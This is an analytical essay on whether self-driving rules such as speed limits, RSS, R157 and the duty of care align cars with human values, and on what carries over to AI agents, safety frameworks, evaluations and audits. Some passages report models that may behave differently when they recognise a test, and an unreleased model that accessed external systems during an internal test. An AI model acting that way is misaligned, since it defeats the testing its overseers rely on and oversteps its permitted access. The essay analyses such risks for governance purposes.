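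Together with more recent work on law and AI, this suggests four tests for a driving rule:

1. Its values come from a legitimate source.
2. It guides conduct even when no blame would follow.
3. It covers cases that nobody listed.
4. The people it affects can revise it.

The test about blame draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose work Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. Hart distinguished people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct from people who obey it only to avoid punishment. A car doesn't fear punishment, so the distinction has to apply to its design. The test is whether the rule still affects the driving when nobody could blame the manufacturer. Rakow and colleagues give the example of a lorry slowing slightly to let another finish overtaking, although no regulation requires this.

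The range of situations that driving rules cover matters more for software than for people. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* notes that society presumes someone who passes a driving test has the common sense to behave ethically in new situations. Society doesn't presume this of automated vehicles, and probably shouldn't.

Gabriel concludes that it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality, because people once accepted many practices that now look like serious injustices.

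### How five kinds of rule perform

| | Legitimate source | Guides conduct without blame | Covers unlisted cases | Open to revision by those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | Mostly | Only as a maximum | No | Yes, through elections |
| RSS | Weak | Partly | Partly | Hardly |
| R157's reference drivers | Partly | Hardly | No | Only through governments |
| Tested competencies | Partly | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle | Partly |
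| Risk weights | No | Yes | Mostly | No, unless the developer allows it |

Speed limits have the best source, because elected governments set them or appoint the people who do. The Welsh government lowered its default limit in 2023, and a later government could raise it again. But it is not entirely clear what a legislature endorses when it sets a limit. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers generally expect only partial enforcement, so perfect compliance may produce results that nobody wanted, such as a car that refuses to speed in a medical emergency. A limit also doesn't make a car that is already below it slow down when children are on the pavement.

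RSS applies to many more situations than a speed limit, since its formulas work for any two cars whose positions and speeds the software can measure. But it has much less legitimacy, because a supplier wrote the model and developers mostly choose the parameter values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to settle those values in discussion with regulators, early enough for the whole industry to use them. That would have made the model more legitimate, though cyclists and parents would still have depended on regulators to represent them.

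Governments voted for the simulated reference drivers in R157, but an association of carmakers supplied the first one. The reference drivers cover three motorway emergencies and do little to guide conduct in crashes they classify as unpreventable, where the regulation's more general duties have to apply instead. Someone who thinks a reference driver reacts too slowly has to persuade a government to propose an amendment in Geneva.

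Tested competencies have advantages in principle. A duty to be considerate applies on an empty street at night and in situations no examiner has thought of, and the British government consulted the public about its wording. These advantages largely disappear when a developer turns "considerate" into a speed or a gap, because the public has no say in that number.

Risk weights apply more broadly than speed limits, but the public has less control over them. A planner that multiplies each person's risk by a weight does so for every path it considers, whether or not anyone could sue. It can do this even in situations that no rule mentions, as long as it can estimate the probability and severity of a collision. But the developer chooses the weights and need not publish them or change them when a cyclist objects.

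None of the five passes all four tests, and combining them only partly solves the problem. If a car obeys a democratically set speed limit and uses well-designed risk weights below it, the public has chosen only the maximum speed, and the company still decides how the car treats people at lower speeds.

### Law as a public record of values

The argument that these rules amount to alignment begins with *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022), which proposes using law to show AI systems what society values, as well as to deter bad behaviour. Lawmaking turns vague human goals into directives that other people can read and apply. Values could also come from surveys, people who label situations as ethical or unethical, or developers' own beliefs, but Nay objects that none of these sources has an authoritative way to combine many people's views into one answer. Legislatures have such a process, and courts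 can settle disputes about what the resulting law means.

Nay also sees an advantage in legal standards, which are open-ended duties such as taking reasonable care. A developer can't list every situation a car will meet, just as parties to a contract can't foresee everything that might happen between them. A standard lets people form a shared expectation and extend it to cases they never discussed.

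Kolt and colleagues call this field legal alignment and distinguish it from deciding who is liable. They value law partly because courts test it in real disputes, so it becomes more detailed as decisions accumulate. A century of careless driving cases probably contains more guidance on driving near children, on ice and past parked vans than any company's statement of principles.

But those cases are a biased sample of driving, because they mostly reach court after something has gone wrong. If a driver passes the van at 20 mph and no child appears, no judge considers whether 12 mph would have been better. Hardly anyone sues a driver for passing at 5 mph and delaying the people behind. Court decisions are therefore much better evidence of what people condemn after an injury than of how much delay they would accept to prevent one.

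Nay concedes that law partly reflects who has held political power, so it doesn't perfectly aggregate what citizens want. The higher American freeway limits are an example, since drivers could vote for them at the expense of people living beside the road.

### Building the duty of care into a car

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, has tried to turn this legal record into requirements for vehicles. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, a project with Ford began with the company's policy of always following the law. Gerdes and the Ford team asked whether the policy applied to automated driving, and when it might be ethical for a car to break a traffic law. They looked beyond the traffic code to appeal rulings and jury instructions, and found a social contract among road users, centred on the duty of care.

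In *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes argues that society has already decided how safe is safe enough through the duty of care. In the United States, this duty requires drivers to act reasonably, keep a lookout and control their speed and movement. A developer can make it the top-level safety goal and derive engineering requirements from it.

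This approach does well on most of the tests. The duty comes from public institutions, applies in unfamiliar situations, and can change as courts decide new cases. It would also govern how the car drives before any crash. The difficulty is translating the word "reasonably" into engineering terms. Gerdes offers a simple model for doing this, but accepts that it leaves developers some freedom to differ. Two companies could both adopt the duty of care and still pass the same van at different speeds, one at 12 mph and the other at 20, so the child's risk would depend on which company's car came down the street.

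### Goal functions set by the public

A more direct method is to ask people how the car should behave. Reed and colleagues start from an ethical goal function, a mathematical description of the behaviour that society considers desirable. They want it to have "democratic legitimacy", meaning that communities where the vehicles operate should help shape it.

They tried to begin this process with a survey and workshops about a self-driving bus. They proposed eight dimensions of value and found that participants gave most weight to safety, legality and trust, and least to cost. They drew several "ethical red lines" from the areas of broad agreement. One is that all road users should receive equal protection.

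Most people would support that principle, but it doesn't determine how a car should pass a cyclist when another car is coming the other way. In the earlier example, giving everyone equal weight left the cyclist with twice the passenger's risk, while equalising the risks caused slightly more injuries in total. Both policies protect everyone equally in some sense. Gabriel warns of the same problem in statements of AI ethics, where agreement on a word such as "fairness" can hide disagreement about what it requires.

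Reed and colleagues sensibly propose, as a next step, showing participants simulated vehicles in tightly controlled scenes, asking which behaviour they find acceptable, and using the results to help set the parameters. For example, residents could watch a car pass the same van at several speeds, first from the passenger seat and then from the pavement. Their answers might conflict, but they would at least be disagreeing about a particular speed. A developer would still have to decide how to combine the answers, and someone would have to represent children too young to take part.

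### The argument that the rules only allocate liability

A sceptic can accept that driving rules could do all this and still deny that the existing ones do. RSS assigns responsibility for crashes, and its inventors promise only that an automated car won't cause one. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, each road user may assume that everyone else obeys the model's principles. If someone doesn't, the proof of safety no longer holds, but it is still clear who is responsible, which is very useful to a company that expects to be sued.

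Industry's role in creating the rules is also a reason for suspicion. Mobileye sells driving systems, carmakers supplied a model of the driver their cars must match, and the voting members behind IEEE 2846 are companies. Kolt and colleagues mention a general version of this problem, known as legal endogeneity, in which organisations gain control over the laws meant to control them.

The sceptic's best evidence is that the rules have little effect on a car that already complies with them. Rakow and colleagues point out that a car can keep every required distance and still intimidate a cyclist. A company that cares only about liability has no reason to leave more room, and where courts treat compliance as a defence, it can still design its cars to only just meet the rules.

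This argument is largely right about the permitted range, but the rules do more than allocate blame. Even if a government made manufacturers immune from every compensation claim, R157 would still change how cars drive, because manufacturers can't get approval for a system that fails to meet it. A car with RSS in its software would still brake when the gap became too short. By contrast, Britain's 2018 law making insurers pay for crashes caused by automated vehicles is close to pure liability allocation. It determines who compensates the victim and sets no following distance or reaction time.

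Industry authorship is also limited evidence of whether a rule is good. A company can write a good rule, and engineers who build the vehicles know things that legislators don't. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a particular value in the rule reflects that knowledge or the company's interests, especially when the committee publishes the rule without its reasons.

### Avoiding crashes that someone else causes

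RSS and R157 both require the automated car to avoid a crash that another driver causes, if it can do so safely. This counts against the liability-only view. Mobileye states the requirement as the last of its five rules and gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The car must swerve into the next lane if that would avoid the crash without causing another, even if swerving breaks a rule about lane markings.

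These rules protect careless people from their own mistakes, as most people would want. A rule designed only to limit the manufacturer's liability would let the car stay in its lane whenever somebody else was at fault. The rules also put avoiding injury above obeying lane markings, which is a value judgement.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who invented RSS, describe it as a formalism of common sense, "not a formalism of blame according to the law." In their example, a car runs a red light in front of an automated car that has a green light and enough time to stop. The other driver has broken the law, but the automated car must still brake, and it shares responsibility for the crash if it doesn't.

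The duty deserves more weight than the denial. Blame based on common sense is still a form of blame, and the company has also promoted RSS as a way to settle fault in advance. The red-light example is more persuasive than the label because there the model requires something of the car that the traffic light does not.

Even so, the duty applies only once a collision threatens, and by then the car's options depend on its earlier speed. In the earlier motorway example, a duty to brake and swerve as well as possible would not have made the car slow down beside the queue before anyone pulled out. These rules do protect people who make mistakes, but mostly in the last two or three seconds before a possible collision.

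### Common driving and good driving

Codified rules can also correct what software learns from people, a use that has little to do with liability. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo, distinguish empirical expectations, which are beliefs based on experience about what other drivers will do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what those drivers ought to do. At a quiet stop sign, many Americans expect the next driver to roll through slowly but think that drivers should stop.

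A policy trained on recorded driving learns the common behaviour, whether or not it is right. Gabriel argues more generally that we cannot work out what AI ought to do just by studying what people do, since people may be mistaken. An explicit rule, such as one requiring a full stop, can override behaviour the software has learned from recordings. Recordings also contain few emergencies, so they provide the least guidance in some of the most important cases.

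This only works if the rule comes from something other than the habit. A speed limit set near the 85th percentile of measured speeds doesn't meet that condition, because it is based on how people already drive.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues add a third category, furtherance expectations, for behaviour that would improve road transport but that society doesn't yet demand. The 0.35-second response in R157's cut-in rule might be an example, since no one expects a human to respond that fast. They place good driving mainly in the normative category, with some overlap with the other two.

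It is still unclear who decides what drivers ought to do. One partial answer borrows from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A parent could reasonably reject a rule that let cars pass a parked van at 30 mph with a metre to spare, and a passenger could reasonably reject one that required walking pace beside every parked vehicle in the city. Scanlon's test rules out these extremes, but it may not select one of the many speeds between them.

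### Checking a car's path against people's reasons

Another way to judge alignment is to examine what the car does, regardless of where its rules came from. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on the theory of meaningful human control, which has two conditions. Tracking requires a vehicle's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the people involved. Tracing requires that a suitably informed person can be identified as responsible for that behaviour. Tracking corresponds roughly to value alignment and tracing to liability, and a car could meet either condition without the other.

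Their method measures tracking. It gives each possible path a score between 0 and 1 for how well it serves each party, and combines the scores:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

The weights, w, add up to 1. In the test case, a car is behind a cyclist doing 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit, no oncoming traffic and a line the car may not cross. The three parties are a policymaker who wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants space and doesn't want a car close behind for long. The car can stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap.

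With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and lawfully following the cyclist scored lowest. Other weights produced different winners.

The result depends on the scoring formulas as well as the weights. The formulas cut the policymaker's score to 0.82 when the car is a metre over the line, but they cut the driver's score to 0.14 when the car has followed for ten seconds beyond the driver's patience. Following for too long also lowers the cyclist's score, so waiting reduces two of the three scores, while crossing the line reduces one fairly mildly. The researchers cite studies of impatient drivers and of cyclists who speed up when a car follows them, so these penalties have some basis. But they chose the rates themselves, and a steeper penalty for crossing the line might have changed the ranking.

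It is also odd that a method meant to represent the cyclist's reasons gives the highest score to the overtake that leaves the cyclist the least room. Real cyclists might say that the formula misrepresents their reasons. To avoid ignoring anyone, the method includes a balance factor that lowers the total score when the weights are uneven and reduces it to zero if one party has no weight. But for any given set of weights, the factor multiplies every path's score by the same amount, so it can't change which path ranks first.

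The method is more useful for examining a car than for certifying it as aligned. It works on the output of any planner and can be run in reverse, so an investigator could start with the path a car took and ask which weights would make that path the best choice. If a fleet's overtakes were the best choice only with most of the weight on the driver's time, the company would have to explain that weighting.

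### A negotiated compromise

The evidence fits a view between the two extremes, in which a parameter records a compromise between people with different interests and constrains the car's conduct without giving the car values. For example, the EU's two braking rates for shuttles can protect standing passengers and cyclists without the shuttle needing to care about either.

A compromise has an advantage over a theory of value, because people can accept it for different reasons. A parent may want a 20 mph limit for a child's safety, a shopkeeper for a more pleasant street and an insurer for fewer claims. Gabriel, following the philosopher John Rawls, calls this an overlapping consensus. An article in ERCIM News similarly recommends that automated vehicles follow simple rules, which developers set in advance with the consent of all road users. Simple rules also make the vehicles easier to predict,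 so people can adjust their behaviour around them.

Existing rules fall far short of having everyone's consent. The residents of a street, for example, have no direct part in the UN's votes on vehicle regulations. A compromise reached without the people who bear the risk may only be a deal among the others, so the source of a parameter matters even when its value looks reasonable.

Gabriel distinguishes minimalist alignment, which ties a system to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which aims for the best scheme. Driving rules at their best achieve minimalist alignment. Kolt and colleagues likewise describe legal alignment as a "lower bound", necessary but not sufficient. By the minimalist standard, a well-made speed limit or cut-in rule aligns a car with human values in the situations it covers, so it does more than allocate liability.

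The car has values apart from the rules, so the middle view is less convincing where it suggests otherwise. A trained driving policy already trades time against risk at some rate, and so does a planner with weights. The rules rule out the worst results, but within those limits the company's choices and the habits in its training data still determine how the car behaves toward people.

Rakow and colleagues have tried to define how far a vehicle may depart from values that no rule enforces. They imagine a second agent that represents the vehicle's social and moral obligations but cannot stop the vehicle, and ask how often the vehicle may ignore that agent before it counts as misaligned. One of their suggestions is a quota, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled. A quota could work for fuel use, because an economical mile can offset a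 wasteful one, but it would work badly for safety, because giving one cyclist enough room does not help another whom the car passes too closely. Rakow and colleagues acknowledge that a precise definition of value alignment is still an open problem.

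## What carries over to other AI systems

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text, give advice and write code. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, so it can also send emails, run software or spend money.

AI agents also trade time against risk. Suppose an office asks an agent to free up space on a shared server, and the agent finds a folder that nobody has opened for two years. Deleting it immediately saves time but may destroy the only copy of something important. Asking the owner first takes two minutes of that person's day. As with the parked van, the agent's training largely determines what it does, even if nobody chose a rate for trading minutes against lost files.

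People who work on AI safety often look to aviation and nuclear power for lessons. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) draws on both, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, uses both as a standard of rigour. Most of the parallels with driving below do not come from these papers. Driving is in some ways a closer comparison, because road rules cover an everyday product that puts strangers at risk.

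### Why driving was easier to codify

A car can do little except steer, brake and accelerate, so engineers can describe its behaviour as a path and write rules that exclude some paths. An AI agent's actions are as varied as the software it can reach. Even the same command, such as deleting a folder, can be harmless or ruinous depending on how much the folder matters to someone.

All cars also obey the same physics, so anyone can calculate that a car that takes 0.35 seconds to respond at 108 km/h travels 10.5 metres in that time. AI developers have response times too. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure is specific, but no formula converts it into an amount of harm, since a model might write a few paragraphs in 35 seconds or erase a database. The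 figure also excludes the time it takes to notice that something is wrong, because the count starts with the order.

Police, hospitals and insurers count crashes, and researchers can divide the total by miles driven. Some harm from AI is equally visible, such as stolen money, but someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never discover that it was bad. AI use also has no obvious equivalent of the mile, since one conversation may last ten seconds and another ten hours. The catastrophes that worry developers most have never happened, so nobody can measure how often they occur.

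Driving rules could build on a century of court decisions and on licensed human drivers. General-purpose AI lacks these foundations for its work as a whole but has them for parts of it. Courts have long dealt with negligent accountants and doctors, so a standard for an agent that prepares tax returns could draw on existing case law.

Finally, vehicle regulators can refuse approval, but AI models don't have to pass an equivalent test before release. An American executive order of June 2026 created a 30-day window in which the government can examine some of the most capable models before release. However, participation is voluntary, and officials have no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The government can hold a model back in other ways, such as export controls, but these aren't a published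 standard that a developer can design to. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledges that leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for these risks and calls for mandatory federal requirements.

Whether a system meets these conditions depends on its job more than on its technology. An agent that only pays invoices has few possible actions, causes losses that an accountant can count, and does work that human clerks also do. A regulator could write fairly exact rules for it. The same model would meet almost none of the conditions if a company sold it as a general assistant.

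### Four devices and their counterparts

| Device in driving | Nearest counterpart in general AI | What it makes explicit | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds | Capability thresholds | Which abilities require stronger safeguards | How strong the safeguards must be, and whether a model has reached the threshold |
| Reference driver | None established, though a careful professional might serve | The level of care | Which professional, and how to allow for a machine's speed and scale |
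| Tested competencies | Evaluations before release | What the developer tested and how the model performed | The choice of tests and the pass mark |
| Safety case | Safety cases and risk reports | The argument and its assumptions | How much risk is acceptable, and often how much evidence outsiders see |

### Capability thresholds

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. The company won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

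These thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that a model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity for the first time. This means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A capability threshold works more like a vehicle class than a speed limit, because it depends on what a model could do rather than what it does. Reaching the threshold triggers extra precautions, much as a lorry's weight means its driver needs a special licence. The word "sufficiently" does not specify how much risk may remain after those precautions. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee.

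A developer can also change its thresholds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

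Judging whether a model has reached a threshold is difficult too. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. With speed limits, by contrast, a legislature sets the limit and the police measure the speed, both independently of the company that sells the car.

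Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds, since one written before anyone has seen the capability may turn out to be too strict or too loose. R157's original speed ceiling lasted only two years, and AI models change far more in that time than motorways do. But outsiders can't tell a correction from a convenient relaxation unless the company publishes the old wording, the new wording and its reasons for the change.

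### A careful professional as the benchmark

AI agents have no established equivalent of R157's reference driver. One could extend Widen and Koopman's "computer driver" proposal to other work, so that a developer would be responsible for an agent that did a job less carefully than a competent professional would. In the server example, a careful administrator would check for a backup and ask the folder's owner before deleting anything.

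English law has a similar standard for skilled work. Since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. Courts could similarly ask whether a responsible body of administrators, accountants or programmers supports what an AI agent did. The standard would work less well for a general assistant, because a single request may involve law, medicine and household budgeting, and no one profession covers all three.

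Scale is a bigger problem. An administrator who handles 20 old folders a day and wrongly deletes one in 10,000 makes a mistake about once every two working years. If copies of an agent handle a million folders a day at the same error rate, they make 100 mistakes a day. Each decision would meet the human standard, but the total harm might still be unacceptable. An agent can also check for a backup in a second or two, so skipping the check is less excusable than it would be for a busy person. A standard for agents could assume machine abilities where they matter, as R157's cut-in rule does.

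Developers already compare models with people, but mostly to measure ability. Lehane, for example, writes that agents can perform some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. That comparison doesn't show whether an agent would stop and ask when a careful researcher would.

### Evaluations before release

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. According to Lehane, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation that its Astra model had to pass before the company used it more widely internally. As with a driving test, this raises the question of who sets the pass mark.

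Many AI evaluations also test for abilities that the developer hopes the model lacks, whereas a learner driver wants to show ability. A good drive is evidence that the learner can drive, but a model's failure to help design a weapon may mean only that the testers didn't get the best out of it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* therefore lists an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during evaluations among the features that developers' policies share.

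Tests meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability also stop being useful once models score near the maximum, whereas a driving test remains useful when nearly everyone passes because it checks for a minimum. A blog post on Anthropic's document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that this has happened to the company's best task-based tests for automated research. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but the blogger thought it did so with noticeably less conviction.

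A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a model might learn to do it without anyone intending it. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models during real use, and *Managing frontier AI risk* makes close monitoring part of internal deployment.

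### Safety cases and outside reviewers

R185 requires carmakers to present a safety case to an approval authority. OpenAI wants similar documentation before any laboratory continues a leading-edge training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match aviation's rigour. *Managing frontier AI risk* also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

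Anthropic's *Risk Report* contains an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, has eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Four claims support it, each stating only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

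Several modest pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion, but only if no single cause could make them all misleading. Likewise, a second sensing system adds little protection to a car if fog affects both systems. If models behaved well whenever they detected a test, this could distort both the company's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones. Numbering the claims helps a critic find this problem but doesn't solve it.

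In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

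That kind of safety is much less reassuring than Anthropic's overall rating implies, because it will disappear as models improve. A delivery robot may be safe because it can't exceed walking pace, but that doesn't show its software could handle a motorway.

The review was useful but far from type approval. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. METR had more access for its later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

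Carmakers also have trade secrets, but an approval authority can see them and refuse to approve the car. METR can only publish its disagreement with an AI company. For example, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 document didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the White House Accord, a set of commitments that should make outside checking more common. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance. The controls should ensure that models don't access systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem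 Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The dates are explicit, but the companies mostly decide what the standards contain. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who checks a company against its own standard can show that the company met the standard, but not that the standard was high enough. IEEE 2846 has a similar weakness because it leaves its values to developers.

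### Incomplete contracts

Even with better thresholds and stronger auditors, there would be a more basic problem, which is that the instructions people give an AI system are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare these instructions with a contract, which can't cover everything either. The parties to a contract fail to imagine some events, decide that others aren't worth the cost of drafting, and leave out matters that a court couldn't verify. A reward function, the scoring rule used to train a system, is incomplete for much the same reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

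One of their examples is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later encounters a vase in its path. The robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because law, custom and the fear of losing the job supply the missing term.

A rule against breaking vases would not be enough. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, a broken vase hardly matters, unless the vase is sacred to those patients. Any list of parameters for a general-purpose agent would have to cover endless variations like these, whereas a motorway rule can assume that almost everything on the road is a vehicle.

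Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also use driving as an example. A developer can reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is much harder. Drawing on the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, they warn that strong rewards for what is measurable can make unmeasured behaviour worse, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend their lessons on test practice. It may therefore be better for a developer to reward quick arrival less strongly than they could.

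A partial list of rules can do harm as well as leave gaps. If a regulator measured only how often agents ask before deleting files, developers might build agents that ask constantly. People would soon approve every request without reading it, and the files would be no safer.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will have to draw on norms from outside their reward functions, as the person carrying boxes does. Language models have made this more feasible since 2018 because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, and a current model can usually work out that it should avoid the vase. But a model that knows a norm may still not act on it. The unreleased OpenAI model that accessed external systems had presumably learned from plenty of text about unauthorised access.

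### The case for a partial list

The reply to this argument is that road law is also incomplete and leaves courts to interpret its open-ended duties. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe similar contracts, in which the parties deliberately leave a term open because a court will know more when a dispute arises. But a court may not rule on a widely used agent's behavior until the agent has made millions of deletions. That is a reason to set numbers in advance for actions that are common and hard to reverse.

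In the server example, if two minutes of the owner's time cost $1 and wrongly deleting a folder costs $10,000, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in 10,000. A developer could publish that threshold, along with the most an agent may spend without permission and how long it waits for an answer before acting. Customers could then object that their files are worth more than $10,000, which is harder to do when the tradeoff is only a habit the model picked up in training.

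Driving provides some evidence that this works. Tesla had to withdraw the rolling stops its engineers had specified, while many human drivers still make them. The thresholds for agents would still need a legitimate source and a way for the people affected to change them, two of the four tests of alignment that driving rules often fail. They would also need an open-ended duty of care, so that a developer couldn't satisfy the rules with an agent that asks about every file.

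No such list would cover every harm. A spending limit wouldn't stop an agent from giving a lonely customer bad advice, and no one has proposed a convincing unit for measuring that harm. But spending, deleting and gaining access to other people's systems are specific enough for rules, and the minimum standards due in January are an obvious place to set the first numerical limits. The public will be able to dispute those limits only if the companies publish them.
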